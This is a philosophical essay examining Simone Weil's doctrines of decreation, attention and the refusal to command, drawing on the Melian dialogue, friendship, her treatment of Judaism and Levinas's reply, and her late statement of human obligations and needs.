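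It is doubtful that attention alone leads to loving acts. A torturer may study his victim closely, and he needs the victim's pain to be real. Weil could reply that he is not paying attention in her sense, because he wants something from what he sees. She also said that the highest attention presupposes faith and love. But if attention already includes love, it is no surprise that loving acts follow from it, and we still need to know how someone without love could acquire it.

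It is also unclear how anyone could consent to their own surrender, since deciding to get rid of one's will is another act of will, and succeeding would be something to be proud of. Weil answered that we can only desire that the work "should be done in us", and that trying to do it ourselves is useless. In one of her last notes on the subject, which Matheson quotes, she wrote that God decreates us with our consent. This is similar to falling asleep, which nobody can do by trying hard, though people can lie down and stop resisting.

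This explains how someone could give up control without using more control. But someone still has to consent, and for Weil consent counts only if the person could have refused. The "I" must therefore exist and be free at least until it consents. If every act of attention needs fresh consent, as the idea of a daily practice suggests, the "I" cannot vanish permanently while the practice continues.

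### Who acts, and who loves?

The theologian Rowan Williams (2007), in *Simone Weil and the Necessary Non-existence of God*, examined the difficulties that Weil's idea of an absent God creates for decreation, necessity and love. According to Kathryn Lawson's *Decreation as Destruction or as Creation?*, Williams objects that decreation requires the "I" to dissolve completely, leaving nowhere for ethics to take place. To behave ethically, people have to be able to make promises, refuse orders and apologise for what they have done. It is hard to see how someone with no "I" could do these things, or who would be answerable if they went wrong.

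The same problem arises for love. Weil compared herself to an unwelcome third person in the company of two lovers, and thought she ought to leave so that God and the people she met could be alone together. But a friend in hospital usually wants the company of the particular person visiting. If Weil had made herself transparent, her friend might have received God's love but lost Weil's.

Williams does not object to self-emptying as such. In *To love fully is to empty oneself*, about the Orthodox nun Maria Skobtsova, Williams (2021) argued that the love of one's neighbour has to be disinterested and should dissolve the "fictitious and dangerous role" we give to the isolated ego. Weil could have said the same. But in his book on Dostoevsky, he wrote that loving another person's freedom also means loving oneself appropriately, as an agent through whom God gives freedom to the neighbour (quoted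 in First Things' *Self-love*). So he wants to get rid of the false role and keep the person who was playing it. He also described the spiritual life in St John of the Cross, the Spanish mystic whom Weil admired, as a movement "towards fulfilment, not emptiness" (quoted in Church Life Journal's *Can Christianity Stop at Good Friday?*). John's dark night is a stage that the soul passes through on its way to union with Christ.

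Weil thought that people could still act after giving up the "I". She admired a Breton ship's boy who, when a journalist asked how he had managed a brave deed, replied that there was "nothing else for it". She also retold the story of St Nicholas, who was late for an appointment with God because he had stopped to help a peasant move a cart out of the mud. Both acted without thinking about their own virtue. Weil held that in pure goodness a person sees what the situation requires and cannot help doing it.

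But she went further, comparing such a person to a slave whom a master sends to help someone. The slave, she wrote, is "doing nothing", even if he has to walk barefoot over nails. This makes Williams's objection more serious, because a slave who is doing nothing can take neither credit for helping nor blame for delivering the wrong thing. Weil admitted that people may be mistaken about what God wants them to do, and people who make mistakes need to be able to say that *they* made them.

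In *Decreation and the Ethical Bind*, Yoon Sook Cha (2017) defends decreation as a bond with other people. On Lawson's account, Cha locates ethics in the "in-between", the relation between one person and another, so it does not depend on a sovereign "I". Cha reads Weil alongside later thinkers, including Emmanuel Levinas, who held that another person's claim on us comes before any choice we make. In Cha's reading, obligation arises where the other person's self-affirmation meets one's own dislocation. If so, a person who loses their central place can still be ethical, and may for the first time be able to respond to someone else's need.

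This explains well where obligation comes from, but it says less about who carries it out. A hungry man's claim can be met only by someone who has bread and hands to give it. Mario Von Der Ruhr, in *Decreation and the Ethical Bind*, his review of Cha's book of the same title, admires her reading but has a different worry. Cha derives obligation from a vulnerability that everyone shares, and Von Der Ruhr points out that Schopenhauer and Camus would agree, though neither built his philosophy on God. He thinks Weil's view of why people are precious cannot be understood apart from Christ.

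Henderson addresses agency more directly, asking how anyone can act in the world after annihilating the self. She defines the "I" narrowly, as the subject who prefers certain objects and outcomes. Someone who has lost those preferences becomes like a clean window through which God's love passes. Henderson borrows the figure of the "virgin wife" from Amy Hollywood's work on medieval mystics such as Meister Eckhart. The soul is a virgin because it is nothing in itself, and a wife because God works in the world through it. On this reading, contemplation and action are aspects of the same condition.

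Under Henderson's definition, a decreated person can still see, judge and carry bread to the hungry, which answers much of Williams's objection. But this raises a problem, because a doctor who has no preference about whether her patients live seems less loving than one who does. Weil might say that the doctor should care about the patient but not about her own success, but sometimes she asked for more. In her letter to Thibon from Oran, Weil confessed that she had never been able to accept that other people were exposed to harm. She called this a serious failure to submit to God's will, though many readers will think it was one of her best qualities.

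The milder reading has better evidence because "Forms of the Implicit Love of God" supports it. Weil's statements that the "I" should become nothing come from private notes, some of them prayers. Williams's objection is strong against those notes but weaker against the essay, where the person who gives up being the centre of the world is still there to love their neighbour.

Matheson reports that feminist scholars have criticised decreation because societies have so often demanded self-sacrifice from women and racialised minorities, many of whom have only recently been able to claim a self of their own. She replies that Christ gave up a power he already had, that nobody can empty themselves of something they do not have, and that Weil always required consent. Weil's account of affliction strengthens this reply, because it makes crushing another person's "I" the worst thing anyone can do to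 them. But Weil also thought that everyone is born with the false divinity, including people oppressed all their lives, and she called the slave "in a sense a model". A woman whose family has always told her to efface herself could read those notes and conclude that her family was right.

### Does the doctrine license self-harm?

Many readers have seen Weil's death as decreation carried to its conclusion, but she does not sound like someone calmly following a plan to starve. Her death certificate, which Matheson quotes, records a verdict of suicide but adds that she refused food "whilst the balance of her mind was disturbed". People who were with her at the end remembered digestive attacks that had made it harder for her to eat. She tried to eat and on some days managed a little bread, peaches and sherry. She also longed for her mother's potato purée.

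Weil was also refusing food long before she developed her theory of decreation, so the theory cannot have started the habit, though it may have given her another reason to continue. Henderson recounts that at six she gave up sugar in solidarity with French soldiers in the First World War. According to Thibon, in 1941 she sent half her ration coupons every month to political prisoners and often made a meal of wild blackberries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that near the end of her life she worried that people would pay more attention to her person than to her thought. It would be unfair to judge decreation by her last illness, but it is reasonable to ask what conduct the idea permits.

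In a New York notebook entry that Matheson quotes, Weil wrote that human beings may destroy only what belongs to them, which means solely the will and "not even" the body. Suicide would therefore be destruction in the sense she condemned. She also criticized people who punish themselves for the sake of it. In the chapter "Training", she compared self-discipline to training a dog. A trainer who beats the animal without method makes it unfit to learn, and she said the wrong sort of asceticism does the same to a person. She also refused to excuse her own exhaustion, partly because giving in to it would mean neglecting other people.

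Other notes are more dangerous, because readers who already feel worthless may recognize their own despair in them and find a religious reason for it. In "Self-Effacement", just after wishing she knew how to disappear, Weil copied out two lines of Racine in which death takes the light from a woman's eyes and gives the daylight back its purity. They are Phèdre's last words in the play, spoken after she has taken poison. In "Training", Weil wrote that she must draw the energy she needed relentlessly out of herself "even though I should die in so doing".

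Weil allowed violence against oneself only when reason shows that duty requires it or when grace gives an irresistible push. The second case is more worrying, because illness can produce irresistible pushes too. As a test, Weil followed John of the Cross in holding that an inspiration comes from evil if it draws us away from easy and humble obligations. For most people eating is such an obligation, so they should distrust an inner command to stop eating. But the person who feels the command also has to apply the test, and in these notes Weil gave nobody else a part in the decision.

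## Why, for Weil, does love refuse to command?

Weil expected people who had given up being the centre of the world to leave weaker people free to say no, even when they could easily get their own way. She did not think this came naturally to anyone, and she based her account of what does come naturally on an ancient massacre.

### What the Athenians said at Melos

In 416 BC, during its war with Sparta, Athens sent an expedition to Melos, a small neutral island with old ties to Sparta. The Athenians told the Melians to join them or be destroyed. Thucydides wrote the negotiation as a dialogue, which Weil retold in "Forms of the Implicit Love of God".

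The Athenian envoys do not claim that their demand is just. They say people examine what is just only when each side can put equal pressure on the other. Otherwise the strong impose what they can and the weak accept it. The Melians reply that the gods will support them because their cause is just. The envoys see no reason to think so. They say they know that men, by a necessity of nature, command wherever they have the power, and they believe the gods do the same. They add that they did not make this law and that the Melians would follow it too if they were as strong. The Melians refused to give in, so the Athenians razed the city, killed the men and sold the women and children as slaves.

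Weil thought the envoys were right about human nature, because a strong person who took less than he could get would both want something and not want it. She also admired their honesty. She thought that knowing one is being unjust is the next best thing to charity, a light that lasts for a while after charity has gone out. But she disagreed with what they believed about the gods.

People often hold back from using their power, but this still fits the law if they expect to gain by it. A shopkeeper may decline to overcharge a tourist because he wants a good name, and a conqueror may spare a city because he wants taxes. Both are still using their power, only more patiently. Weil meant the rarer case of a person who could command but refrains and gains nothing by it. Such a person has to endure what she called the void, and she thought only grace made that possible.

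This makes the law difficult to disprove, since a cynic can find a hidden advantage behind any act of restraint. Weil admitted that pure cases are extremely rare and that people can dispute each example. She argued that if anyone could prove a case of pure generosity, everybody would admire it, and that whatever people can admire is possible for God. The argument shows at most that God could hold back, and she relied on her account of creation for the claim that he does.

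The dispute about the gods has political consequences, because if God commands wherever he can, a ruler who does the same resembles God. Bustos Cruz argues that Weil gradually distanced herself from Thucydides, and that this strengthened her opposition to Western political theology, which interprets earthly rule through ideas about divine rule.

### Justice between unequals

Two people who cannot force each other have to reach an agreement, which gives them a reason to ask what is fair. Weil saw this in the old symbol of the balanced scales, and she approved of a definition she found in the laws of Sparta, that justice consists in mutual consent. But when one person is much stronger, only that person's will counts, and nothing raises the question of fairness. Weil saw no difference between throwing a stone to drive off a troublesome dog and telling a slave to chase it away.

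Weil held that a just person in the stronger position behaves *exactly* as though the two were equal, down to the smallest details of accent and bearing. A small slight can be enough to turn a person at someone else's mercy back into a thing, just as a light knock can freeze water that has stayed liquid below zero. An employer can do this to a cleaner by looking at his watch while he asks for her opinion.

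Weil also asked something of the weaker person. If a stronger person treats them as an equal, they should not imagine that they really are equal in strength, but should recognise the other's generosity as the only cause of the treatment. Weil called this recognition gratitude. If a stronger person treats them badly, they should see that the treatment is unjust and also that it follows from the mechanism of human nature, and they should neither submit nor revolt.

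This justice includes what we usually call charity. Weil noted that Christ in the Gospel calls the people who fed him "the just", never the loving or the charitable. She thought we invented the distinction between justice and charity because it suits those who have something to give. If justice lets a man keep his bread, he can feel pleased with himself for giving some away, and the hungry man must either feel no gratitude or grovel. Ordinary almsgiving, she wrote, *buys* the person who receives it. She saw nothing surprising in a man with bread giving a piece to someone starving, but it surprised her that anyone could do so with a gesture unlike the one we use to pay for something.

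Weil claims that whatever people want, in crime or in the highest virtue, they want first of all to want it freely. To want another person to exist, as a person and not as a useful body, is therefore to want them to have this power of free consent. But command backed by overwhelming force leaves only one will at work. A kind master who gives people orders for their own good may feed and shelter them, but he takes away the free consent that someone who loved them would want them to have.

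For Weil, the just person imitates God's abdication and, as far as a creature can, the Creator's generosity. A person who treats a powerless stranger as an equal accepts being diminished, as God did in creating. Weil wrote that the effort of attention "will not extend his power" and only lets another being exist. Both people recognise that it is better not to command wherever one has the power, and Weil said that this thought, if it fills the whole soul, is true faith. She quoted, as equal to the Gospel, a passage from the Egyptian *Book of the Dead* in which a dead man pleads that he never made his voice haughty and never caused anyone fear.

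Weil applied the same standard to punishment. She thought a just court attends to the accused as a human being and wishes to preserve his power of free consent, including, ideally, consent to the penalty. She even said that a death sentence for a minor offence, imposed in this spirit, would be less horrible than six months in a French prison of her day. Weil was right that courts can degrade people by their manner, but few prisoners would choose death over six months in prison, and here she gave the court's manner more weight than the sentence itself.

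A more general objection is that her rule leaves the weak as dependent as before. Philosophers in the republican tradition, among them Philip Pettit, hold that people are unfree if somebody *could* interfere with them at will, even if he never does. A slave whose master always speaks to him as an equal is still a slave, and the master may treat him differently tomorrow. Weil's account of justice between two people does not answer this objection, although her politics partly does. Thibon quotes a note in which Weil says that if we know which way the scales of society are tilted, we must add weight to the lighter side. She called justice a "fugitive from the camp of conquerors", because as soon as the weaker side wins, the other side is the one that needs help.

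### True and false religions

Weil drew a test for religions from the Athenians' mistake about the gods. She wrote that religions which conceive of a God who keeps his distance, apparently absent but secretly present, are the true religion translated into different languages. She considered religions that represent God "as commanding wherever he has the power" false, and wrote that "even if they are monotheistic, they are idolatrous."

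Weil distinguished true religion from idolatry by what people admire in the God they worship, rather than by the usual criteria of how many gods they worship or whether they worship an image. If they admire power as such, reducing the number of gods to one only concentrates the power. In a sentence from *Gravity and Grace* that Yourgrau quotes, she says that God gives himself to human beings "either as powerful or as perfect", and that they have to choose.

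Caum treats this as Weil's criterion of true religion and pairs it with her notebook remark that the false God turns suffering into violence and the true God turns violence into suffering. The first half describes what Weil noticed in herself during her headaches, when pain made her want to hurt somebody. The second half describes the cross, where violence stops because the person who suffers it does not pass it on. Weil also refused to treat miracles as evidence for a religion, because several religions report them and they would therefore prove too much. She accepted as proof only beauty, purity and perfection, which nobody has to submit to.

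### Consent that nobody extorts or buys

Weil's task in London in 1943, according to Revue Politique, was to think about how to rebuild France. Her essay "Are We Struggling for Justice?" returned to Melos with the current war in mind. Hitler's opponents said they were fighting for justice, and she wanted to know whether they meant anything different from what the Athenian envoys had already dismissed.

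The essay connects Weil's account of creation to her politics through consent. Creation was God's first abdication, and in the London writings, as Caum notes, the Incarnation is the second. Having given up command, God has to ask for people's consent, again as a beggar. In a notebook passage that Caum quotes, he stands motionless and silent in front of someone who might give him a piece of bread, and time is his waiting. A beggar who could seize the bread but only asks leaves the other person's freedom intact. Weil was struck that people force or disregard one another's consent when God will only ask for it.

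The purpose of justice in the essay is therefore to protect people's ability to consent where they have it, and to try to create the conditions for it where they don't. Weil thought oppression was a hideous caricature of obedience, just as rape is a hideous caricature of love, because consent is missing. She also held that consent cannot be bought. When money becomes people's motive for working, she thought, their obedience resembles prostitution more than rape, since someone has paid for their agreement instead of extorting it.

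Weil still accepted some orders, and in *The Need for Roots* she counted obedience among the needs of the soul. She thought people could consent once to an authority they regard as legitimate and then follow its instructions without debating each one, provided they keep the right to refuse on grounds of conscience. A ship's crew can obey a captain in this way during a storm. Daigle (2020), in *Lire la nécessité*, traces this unusual interest in obedience to Weil's teacher Alain, whose concern with necessity and slavery she adopted. Her ideal of refusing to command therefore means refusing to rule people who have not freely agreed to be ruled.

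Weil's rule against buying consent may cover too much. Almost everyone works for money, and a nurse may need her salary and also love her patients. Weil objected to money as *the* motive, but motives are mixed, and the nurse and her employer may not know what motives would remain if the salary stopped. By the same rule, a believer who obeys God to get to heaven has sold his consent, and one who obeys from fear of hell has given it under threat.

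### Friendship

Love of one's neighbour goes to anyone who needs it, but friendship picks out a particular person, which makes it much easier to confuse with ownership. Weil observed that we attach ourselves to people either because we find some good in them or because we cannot do without them, and that the first kind of attachment often becomes the second over time. For example, someone smokes opium to reach a state he thinks superior and ends up needing a drug that degrades him. In Molière's *The School for Wives*, Arnolphe buys a little girl from her foster mother, intending to bring her up as a good wife, and is desperate for her when she grows up.

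Need of this kind leads to domination. Weil wrote that we are at the mercy of whatever we need unless we own it. A man who cannot live without a woman will therefore either give up his own freedom or want her to lose hers. We also hate what we depend on and feel disgust for what depends on us.

Friendship is the exception, and Weil called it a miracle. Each friend wants both of them to keep the power of free consent. Weil described friendship as agreeing to look from a distance, without coming closer, at the person one needs as one needs food. She added that Eve could not do this with a fruit, even though she wasn't hungry.

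Weil's view is demanding in practice. If one person feels no goodwill at all, the other must suppress his own affection out of respect for that refusal. If one person does not respect the other's independence, the other must end the relationship. Even enjoying a friend's agreement, or wanting it, harms both the friendship and one's intellectual honesty.

Weil wrote that there is no friendship in inequality, which seems to rule out friendship between the powerful and the powerless. Yet in the same essay she said that a destitute person and his benefactor can be friends in the Pythagorean sense, a harmony that makes them equal. The two passages are consistent if the equality lies in their consent, not their means. One friend may be rich and the other poor, as long as neither wants to take advantage of the difference.

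Her standard is harder to accept when she says that even a trace of the wish to please makes friendship impure. People choose birthday presents to please their friends, and nobody is less free afterwards. Weil had good reason to fear flatterers, who please in order to get something, but she condemned the wish itself. By her own description, the friendship that remains contains something like complete indifference, which many people would not want in a friend.

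### Command without orders

A person can dominate others without giving an order or raising a hand. In her essay on the *Iliad*, Weil defined force as whatever turns the person subjected to it into a thing. Killing does this most completely, but a threat can do it to someone who is still alive. She cited the scene where old Priam begs Achilles for the body of his son Hector, whom Achilles has killed. Priam clasps Achilles' knees and kisses his hands. Achilles, moved to think of his own father, gently pushes the old man away. In Weil's reading, Priam did not count at that moment as someone whose presence alters what one does, though she saw no cruelty in the gesture.

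Weil thought that most of the power of force comes from *prestige*, the aura that surrounds the strong because they are visibly indifferent to the weak. The weak absorb this indifference and come to see themselves as negligible. Prestige also draws nations into fighting for things of no value, because a nation that lets a slight pass seems weaker. In 1936, she warned that "one must choose between prestige and peace" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

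In his introduction to *Gravity and Grace*, Thibon unintentionally shows the effect of Weil's own prestige. While staying near his farm, Weil decided that a young working-class woman from Lorraine had an intellectual vocation, and gave her long commentaries on the Upanishads, the ancient Indian scriptures. Thibon writes that the young woman nearly died of boredom but was too shy and polite to say so. Weil thought she was treating her as an equal. The young woman could have left at any moment, but that freedom was of little use to someone in her position.

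Weil explained this influence through what she called *reading*. An upside-down newspaper shows us odd printed shapes, but once we turn it the right way up, we see words and cannot go back to seeing only shapes. She thought we perceive people the same way. We seem to see worthlessness in the face of a man in rags, rather than infer it from the rags.

People can also impose a reading on someone else. In the chapter "Readings", Weil wrote that forcing people to read themselves as we read them is slavery, and that forcing them to read us as we read ourselves is conquest. "Forms of the Implicit Love of God" gives an example of the first. Weil reported that when enslaved people in America injured a foot or a hand, they would say it did not matter, because it was the master's foot or hand. The criminal courts had a similar effect on the accused. Jokes, tones of voice and ways of not listening made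 him vile in everyone's eyes, including his own, though nobody involved intended any malice.

On this view, justice partly means doubting what one sees. Weil wrote that we should always be ready to admit that another person is quite different from what we read in him, and that "every being cries out silently to be read differently."

But teachers, parents and doctors cannot avoid affecting how people see themselves, and a teacher who tells a discouraged pupil that she is good at mathematics improves the pupil's reading of herself. If every such influence were slavery, Weil could not have taught without enslaving her pupils. The distinction must therefore depend on the word "force". The teacher leaves the pupil free if he points to the problems she has solved and lets her judge for herself, but not if he relies on his authority to settle the matter, even if he is right.

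### What power does to those who hold it

Weil wrote in 1934 that power weighs on those who command as well as on those who obey. In the rest of the remark, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she says that power presses down on the weak *because* it has first enslaved the strong, and that it works through them. Nobody holds power securely. A ruler has rivals abroad and subordinates at home, so he has to keep gathering power just to keep what he has, and he passes the strain downwards. Money and weapons began as means to some purpose, but the struggle turns them into ends that people pursue without limit.

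She therefore expected little from revolutions in which the weak defeat the powerful. She compared hoping for one to hoping that the lighter pan of a scale will sink. If the weak did win, they would inherit the same struggle. The essay on the *Iliad* adds a psychological reason. Force crushes its victims and intoxicates those who have it, who come to believe there are no limits and walk into disasters they would otherwise have foreseen.

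In 1934 Weil looked for a remedy in a different organisation of work, in which workers would understand what they were doing together. By 1942 she held that only grace could interrupt the process in the soul. The two remedies address different parts of the problem. A better organised factory gives its managers fewer occasions to dominate, but it gives them no reason to pass up the occasions that remain. Refusing to command, as Weil described it, also benefits the strong person, because it releases him from a contest he could never finish.

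### Rome, Israel and the replies

Weil applied her test to the religion of her own ancestors. In "Forms of the Implicit Love of God" she ranked the Athenians at Melos above strong people who act unjustly while sincerely believing that their cause is more just than that of the weak. "This was the case," she wrote, "of the Romans and the Hebrews." She thought that Rome worshipped its own power and that Israel worshipped a God who promised power and ordered massacres in the conquest of Canaan.

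Elsewhere she was harsher. In the chapter "Israel" in *Gravity and Grace*, she held Israel responsible for the cruelties of Christendom, including the Inquisition. According to Nueva Sion, an Argentine Jewish magazine, she also associated the Jewish people with "uprooting", one of the worst words in her vocabulary, and linked this to capitalism and totalitarianism. She was writing while the Vichy regime barred Jews from public life. Its laws had driven her out of teaching, and she had responded with a letter to the ministry. In it she said that she had no connection with Jewish tradition, did not know what the word "Jew" meant, and would submit to the law if officials defined the word. Her rule was to add weight to the lighter side of the scales, which in 1942 was clearly the side of the Jews.

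The Jewish philosopher Emmanuel Levinas replied in his 1952 essay "Simone Weil against the Bible". The Nazis had murdered most of his family in Lithuania. He objected that Weil credited foreign sources with whatever was good in the Hebrew Bible and treated the evil in it as specifically Jewish. He admitted that the killing of the Canaanites was hard to read. But he pointed out that these severe texts had taught Jewish conscience an absolute horror of bloodshed, while two thousand years of preaching non-violence had not stopped the rest of the world from shedding blood.

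Weil could have answered that Jews rarely had the power to command anyone during those centuries, and that the law of Melos concerns people who have that power. This would explain why Jews made few conquests, but not why the rabbis, with nobody forcing them, ruled that the commands against the peoples of Canaan no longer applied to any living nation.

Those rabbis matter because Jews have traditionally read the Bible through them, and Weil knew little of their work. They also discussed her question about extorted consent. A passage in the Babylonian Talmud says that God held Mount Sinai over the Israelites like an upturned tub and told them to accept the law or find their graves there. One rabbi observes that this gives the people strong grounds to protest that the law does not bind them. Another replies that they accepted it again, freely, in the time of Esther. Both rabbis treat consent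 given under threat as inadequate, as Weil would have.

Yourgrau is more sympathetic to Weil, but he agrees that she let the parts of Judaism that offended her overshadow the Law, the Psalms and the Prophets. He quotes Zechariah's "not by might nor by power, but by my Spirit" as an example of what the Hebrew Bible contributed. He also thinks she drew attention to a real conflict within the tradition, and some Jewish thinkers accept that conflict and choose the side she rejected. He cites Wyschogrod, who holds that one must take either God or the good as the final authority, and that God, having made heaven and earth, may give a land to one nation and take it from another. For Weil, worshipping a God who was not bound by the good would be idolatry of power.

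Weil's test confuses whether God would ever order an atrocity with whether he commands wherever he can. A perfectly good God might still control everything, and a God who seldom intervened might give a wicked order when he did. Her evidence against the Hebrew Bible mostly concerns atrocities. On command, the Hebrew Bible is much closer to her view than she allowed, since Israel disobeys God through much of it.

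She also applied the test unevenly. In the same essay she tells a Hindu story about King Rama, whom she took to be an incarnation of the second Person of the Trinity. A low-caste man was practising religious austerities, which the law forbade him. Rama, with great regret, killed him with a sword to prevent a scandal among his people. The dead man's soul then fell at Rama's feet and thanked him. Weil conceded that the execution was "quite unjust in one sense", but held that it had the full virtue of a sacrament because it was lawful and came from the hand of God. If she had found this story in the Book of Joshua, she would surely have called it proof that Israel worshipped force.

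According to Nueva Sion's summary of his book on Weil and the Jewish question, the French scholar Robert Chenavier considers the subject marginal to her intellectual development. He also insists that readers should neither skip the harshest passages nor treat them as the key to everything else. He attributes her silence about the persecution to an "illogical logic". To defend the Jews publicly, she would have had to accept membership of a group she refused to belong to, and she resisted every collective identity, sometimes even writing of herself in the masculine. This may explain why she did not speak as a Jew, but not why she could not have spoken for the Jews as a Frenchwoman, as she had for the people of Indochina.

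Chenavier seems right that one can remove Weil's hostility to Judaism without undermining the rest. Her argument that love wants another person's free consent, and that overwhelming command destroys it, doesn't depend on any claim about Israel. But she can't use it to sort whole religions into true and false. She condemned Judaism, yet it produced Luria's *tzimtzum*, the nearest thing to her own God who withdraws. The Christianity she loved also had its Inquisition. Her test works better on a particular story, law or practice, where one can ask whether the people who revere it admire its goodness or only its power. In judging a whole people, she would have done better to follow her own remark about reading, that we should be ready to find that others are quite different from what we read in them.

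## Does refusing to command mean refusing to help or to fight?

Weil did not think so. In her view, someone who never gives orders but walks past a man bleeding in a ditch still fails to love him. In the last year of her life, she drafted a statement of what human beings owe one another and repeatedly begged the Free French to send her on a mission into occupied France.

### The thirsty man and the Samaritan

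In *Gravity and Grace*, Weil wrote that some acts are necessary merely because they are possible. Neither a ruffian nor a saint, she wrote, would refuse a drink to a wounded man dying of thirst when there is water close by. The Athenians at Melos had described a law of the same form, that whoever can command must, but in Weil's example the necessity comes from another person's thirst instead of one's own power. She added that the necessity is harder to see in other cases, and that we have to learn to recognise it and act only where it exists.

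Her claim about the ruffian seems too hopeful. In Jesus's parable of the Good Samaritan, a priest and a Levite see a man whom robbers have left half dead, and both walk past. Weil suggests why when she retells the story in "Forms of the Implicit Love of God". In her version, a little naked flesh lies bleeding and nameless beside the road. The people who pass hardly notice it, and a few minutes later they don't even know that they noticed. They walk on because they never saw a man, not because they weighed his need and decided against him. One traveller stops and pays attention, and what he does next is only the "automatic effect" of that moment. So even when water is nearby, giving it is necessary only for someone who has seen the other person's thirst.

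Weil called this attention "creative" because it attends to something that does not exist, the humanity of the flesh by the road. This makes more sense as a remark about the man's standing than as a literal claim, since he was human before anyone stopped. He no longer counted as a person to anyone, perhaps not even to himself, and Weil observed that people in his state discover they have a voice only when somebody listens to it. The Samaritan spends his energy on someone who will exist independently of him. In Luke's Gospel he pays an innkeeper to look after the man and travels on, gaining neither a servant nor a follower.

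Weil thought this kind of attention was rare, and that warmth of heart and pity were not enough for it. In a passage quoted in pulledquotes' *Simone Weil on paying attention to others*, she recalled a legend in which the Holy Grail belongs to the first person who asks its guardian, a king paralysed by a wound, "What are you going through?" The question leaves the king to say what is wrong, and Weil said that loving one's neighbour fully means being able to ask it.

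Stuart Jesson, in *Compassion consolation and the sharing of attention*, objects that Weil usually treats attention as something one soul does in private, although in compassion two people often share it. A nurse and a frightened patient looking at the same scan, for example, are doing something together that neither could do alone. The criticism fits Weil's lonely traveller on the road. It fits less well with another passage in the same essay, where she wrote that when compassion and gratitude pass between two people in a look, God is present at the point where their eyes meet.

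### Action without a project

Weil called the Samaritan's way of acting "non-active action" ("inactive action" in the English translation of *Gravity and Grace*). She drew the idea from the Bhagavad Gita, a poem she learned Sanskrit to read. Its hero, the warrior Arjuna, sees his relatives and teachers in the opposing army and refuses to fight. The god Krishna tells him to do his duty as a warrior but to give up his attachment to the results.

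Weil applied this to all good action. She thought we should act "not for an object but from necessity", and ask where an act comes from before asking what it is for. God should send us to our neighbour as an archer sends an arrow to its target. She therefore distrusted the phrase "for God". In "Forms of the Implicit Love of God", she wrote that Christ will not thank someone who feeds a starving man for the love of God, because that thought has already been his reward. He has used the starving man as an occasion for doing good. Weil thought that simply looking at a man lying in a ditch takes all of a person's attention, leaving none for thinking about God.

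Anyone carrying water wants the man to drink, however, and famine relief has to be planned months in advance. Weil seems to have objected only to a further project that the help would serve, such as the helper's reputation or salvation. The thirst itself supplies the aim of bringing water. If she had meant to rule out foresight too, her helpers would be useless except in emergencies. A helper with a further project will be a little disappointed if somebody else reaches the wounded man first, whereas one who cared only about his thirst will be relieved. Weil described a similar sign in people who act from a clear view of what is necessary. They may find the work hard, but they feel no spite afterwards and do not think about a reward.

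### How does anyone tell such an impulse from a strong wish?

Weil wanted people to do only the good they cannot help doing, and to increase the amount of such good by paying attention. But a man in a rage cannot help shouting, and he too may feel driven by something greater than himself. Weil knew this, and she distinguished obeying the real relations between things from obeying gravity. When we obey gravity, imagination drives us and we give it flattering names, "including righteousness and God".

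She suggested several ways to tell them apart. We can silence our desires and opinions and hold on to the thought "Thy will be done". Whatever we then feel sure we should do is God's will, she wrote, "even though in certain respects we may be mistaken". We can also wait. If we stay motionless and attentive, a temptation wears itself out, while a good act gathers strength until we cannot help doing it. A third sign is that reason offers several independent motives for an act, yet the act seems to go beyond all of them.

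A person has to apply all these tests to feelings that only he can inspect. Waiting is not reliable either, because people can brood on a grievance for years until revenge feels like a duty. Weil herself conceded, "We can never know that God commands a certain thing." She added that the intention to obey God is enough to save people who put him infinitely higher than themselves, whatever they do, but that it damns those whose God is really their own heart.

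Weil's condition counts against a sincere inquisitor, even though the words "whatever we do" seem to acquit him. She held that people who place God that high never think that what they are doing is good, and an inquisitor is sure that it is. If he followed her rule, he would lose that certainty, but he could still burn heretics. In another note she observed that the hope of a god who purifies evil appears in both the Gita and Hitlerism. She dismissed Hitler's version as imaginary because it relied on an earthly god, but his followers could feel just as innocent as Arjuna. A test based only on the origin of an act needs a check from outside the person acting, and Weil's last writings offer one in the needs of other people.

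### Obligations and needs

In *L'enracinement*, the French original of *The Need for Roots*, Weil (1949) put obligations before rights. She wrote that a man alone in the universe would have no rights but would still have obligations. Brain Pickings' *Simone Weil on the Relationship Between Our Rights and Our Responsibilities* (2016) quotes a translation in which she says that an unrecognised right "is not worth very much", whereas an unrecognised obligation loses none of its force. For example, a starving prisoner's right to food gets him nothing unless a guard recognises it, but the guard is obliged to feed him either way.

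Hunger was Weil's model case of an obligation to help. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her statement that we have an eternal obligation not to let a human being go hungry when we have a chance to help. It also retells a story from the memoirs of Simone de Beauvoir, who studied in Paris at the same time. Weil had wept at the news of a famine in China, and told Beauvoir that the only thing that mattered was a revolution to feed everyone on earth. Beauvoir replied that the problem was to find a meaning for people's existence. Weil looked her up and down and said it was easy to see that she had never gone hungry. Weil later lost faith in the revolution, but she still thought ethics began with food.

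In *Draft for a Statement of Human Obligation* (1943), Weil tried to explain why earthly needs matter so much to someone whose good lies outside the world. She wrote that every person longs for absolute good, and that this longing is the only thing all people have in common. It deserves respect, but because nobody can reach it directly, we can show that respect only by attending to the needs of the body and soul that go with it. She considered it sacrilege when someone starves because of other people's actions or neglect, since it violates what is sacred in that person. Weil held that anyone who feels equal respect for all human beings already recognises the reality she meant, whatever they say they believe, though an unbeliever may find this an indirect reason for sharing food.

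The draft therefore contains one permanent obligation, which is to remedy, as far as one's power and responsibilities allow, every privation that could destroy or damage a human life. The body needs food, warmth, sleep, health, rest, exercise and fresh air. Most of the soul's needs come in pairs that balance each other:

- equality and hierarchy
- consented obedience and liberty
- truth and freedom of expression
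- solitude and social life
- personal and collective property
- punishment and honour
- a share in a common task and personal initiative within it
- security and risk

Because this list includes liberty and initiative, the duty to help does not become permission to rule. A government that feeds its people well but leaves them no liberty or initiative has still failed to meet their needs, on Weil's account. She also held that powerful people may say they cannot do more only after doing everything possible to explain the limit truthfully to those who will suffer by it, in a way that lets them acknowledge the necessity. A hospital with too few beds thus owes the patients it turns away an honest explanation. Weil thought that power is "misplaced" in the hands of anyone who has not fully consented to the obligation.

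But somebody has to decide what people need. Weil assigned this task to the intelligence and said the study of needs must always remain open to revision. She was less cautious about enforcing the results. To satisfy the need for truth, she wanted to ban all propaganda and punish every avoidable falsehood asserted in public. A state with those powers would command a great deal, and its officials would be as subject to the law of Melos as anyone else. Weil's safeguards were a protected domain of free research and the rule that people owe obedience only to an authority they judge legitimate. Both would be hard to maintain if the authority could punish its critics for lying.

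### Help that humiliates

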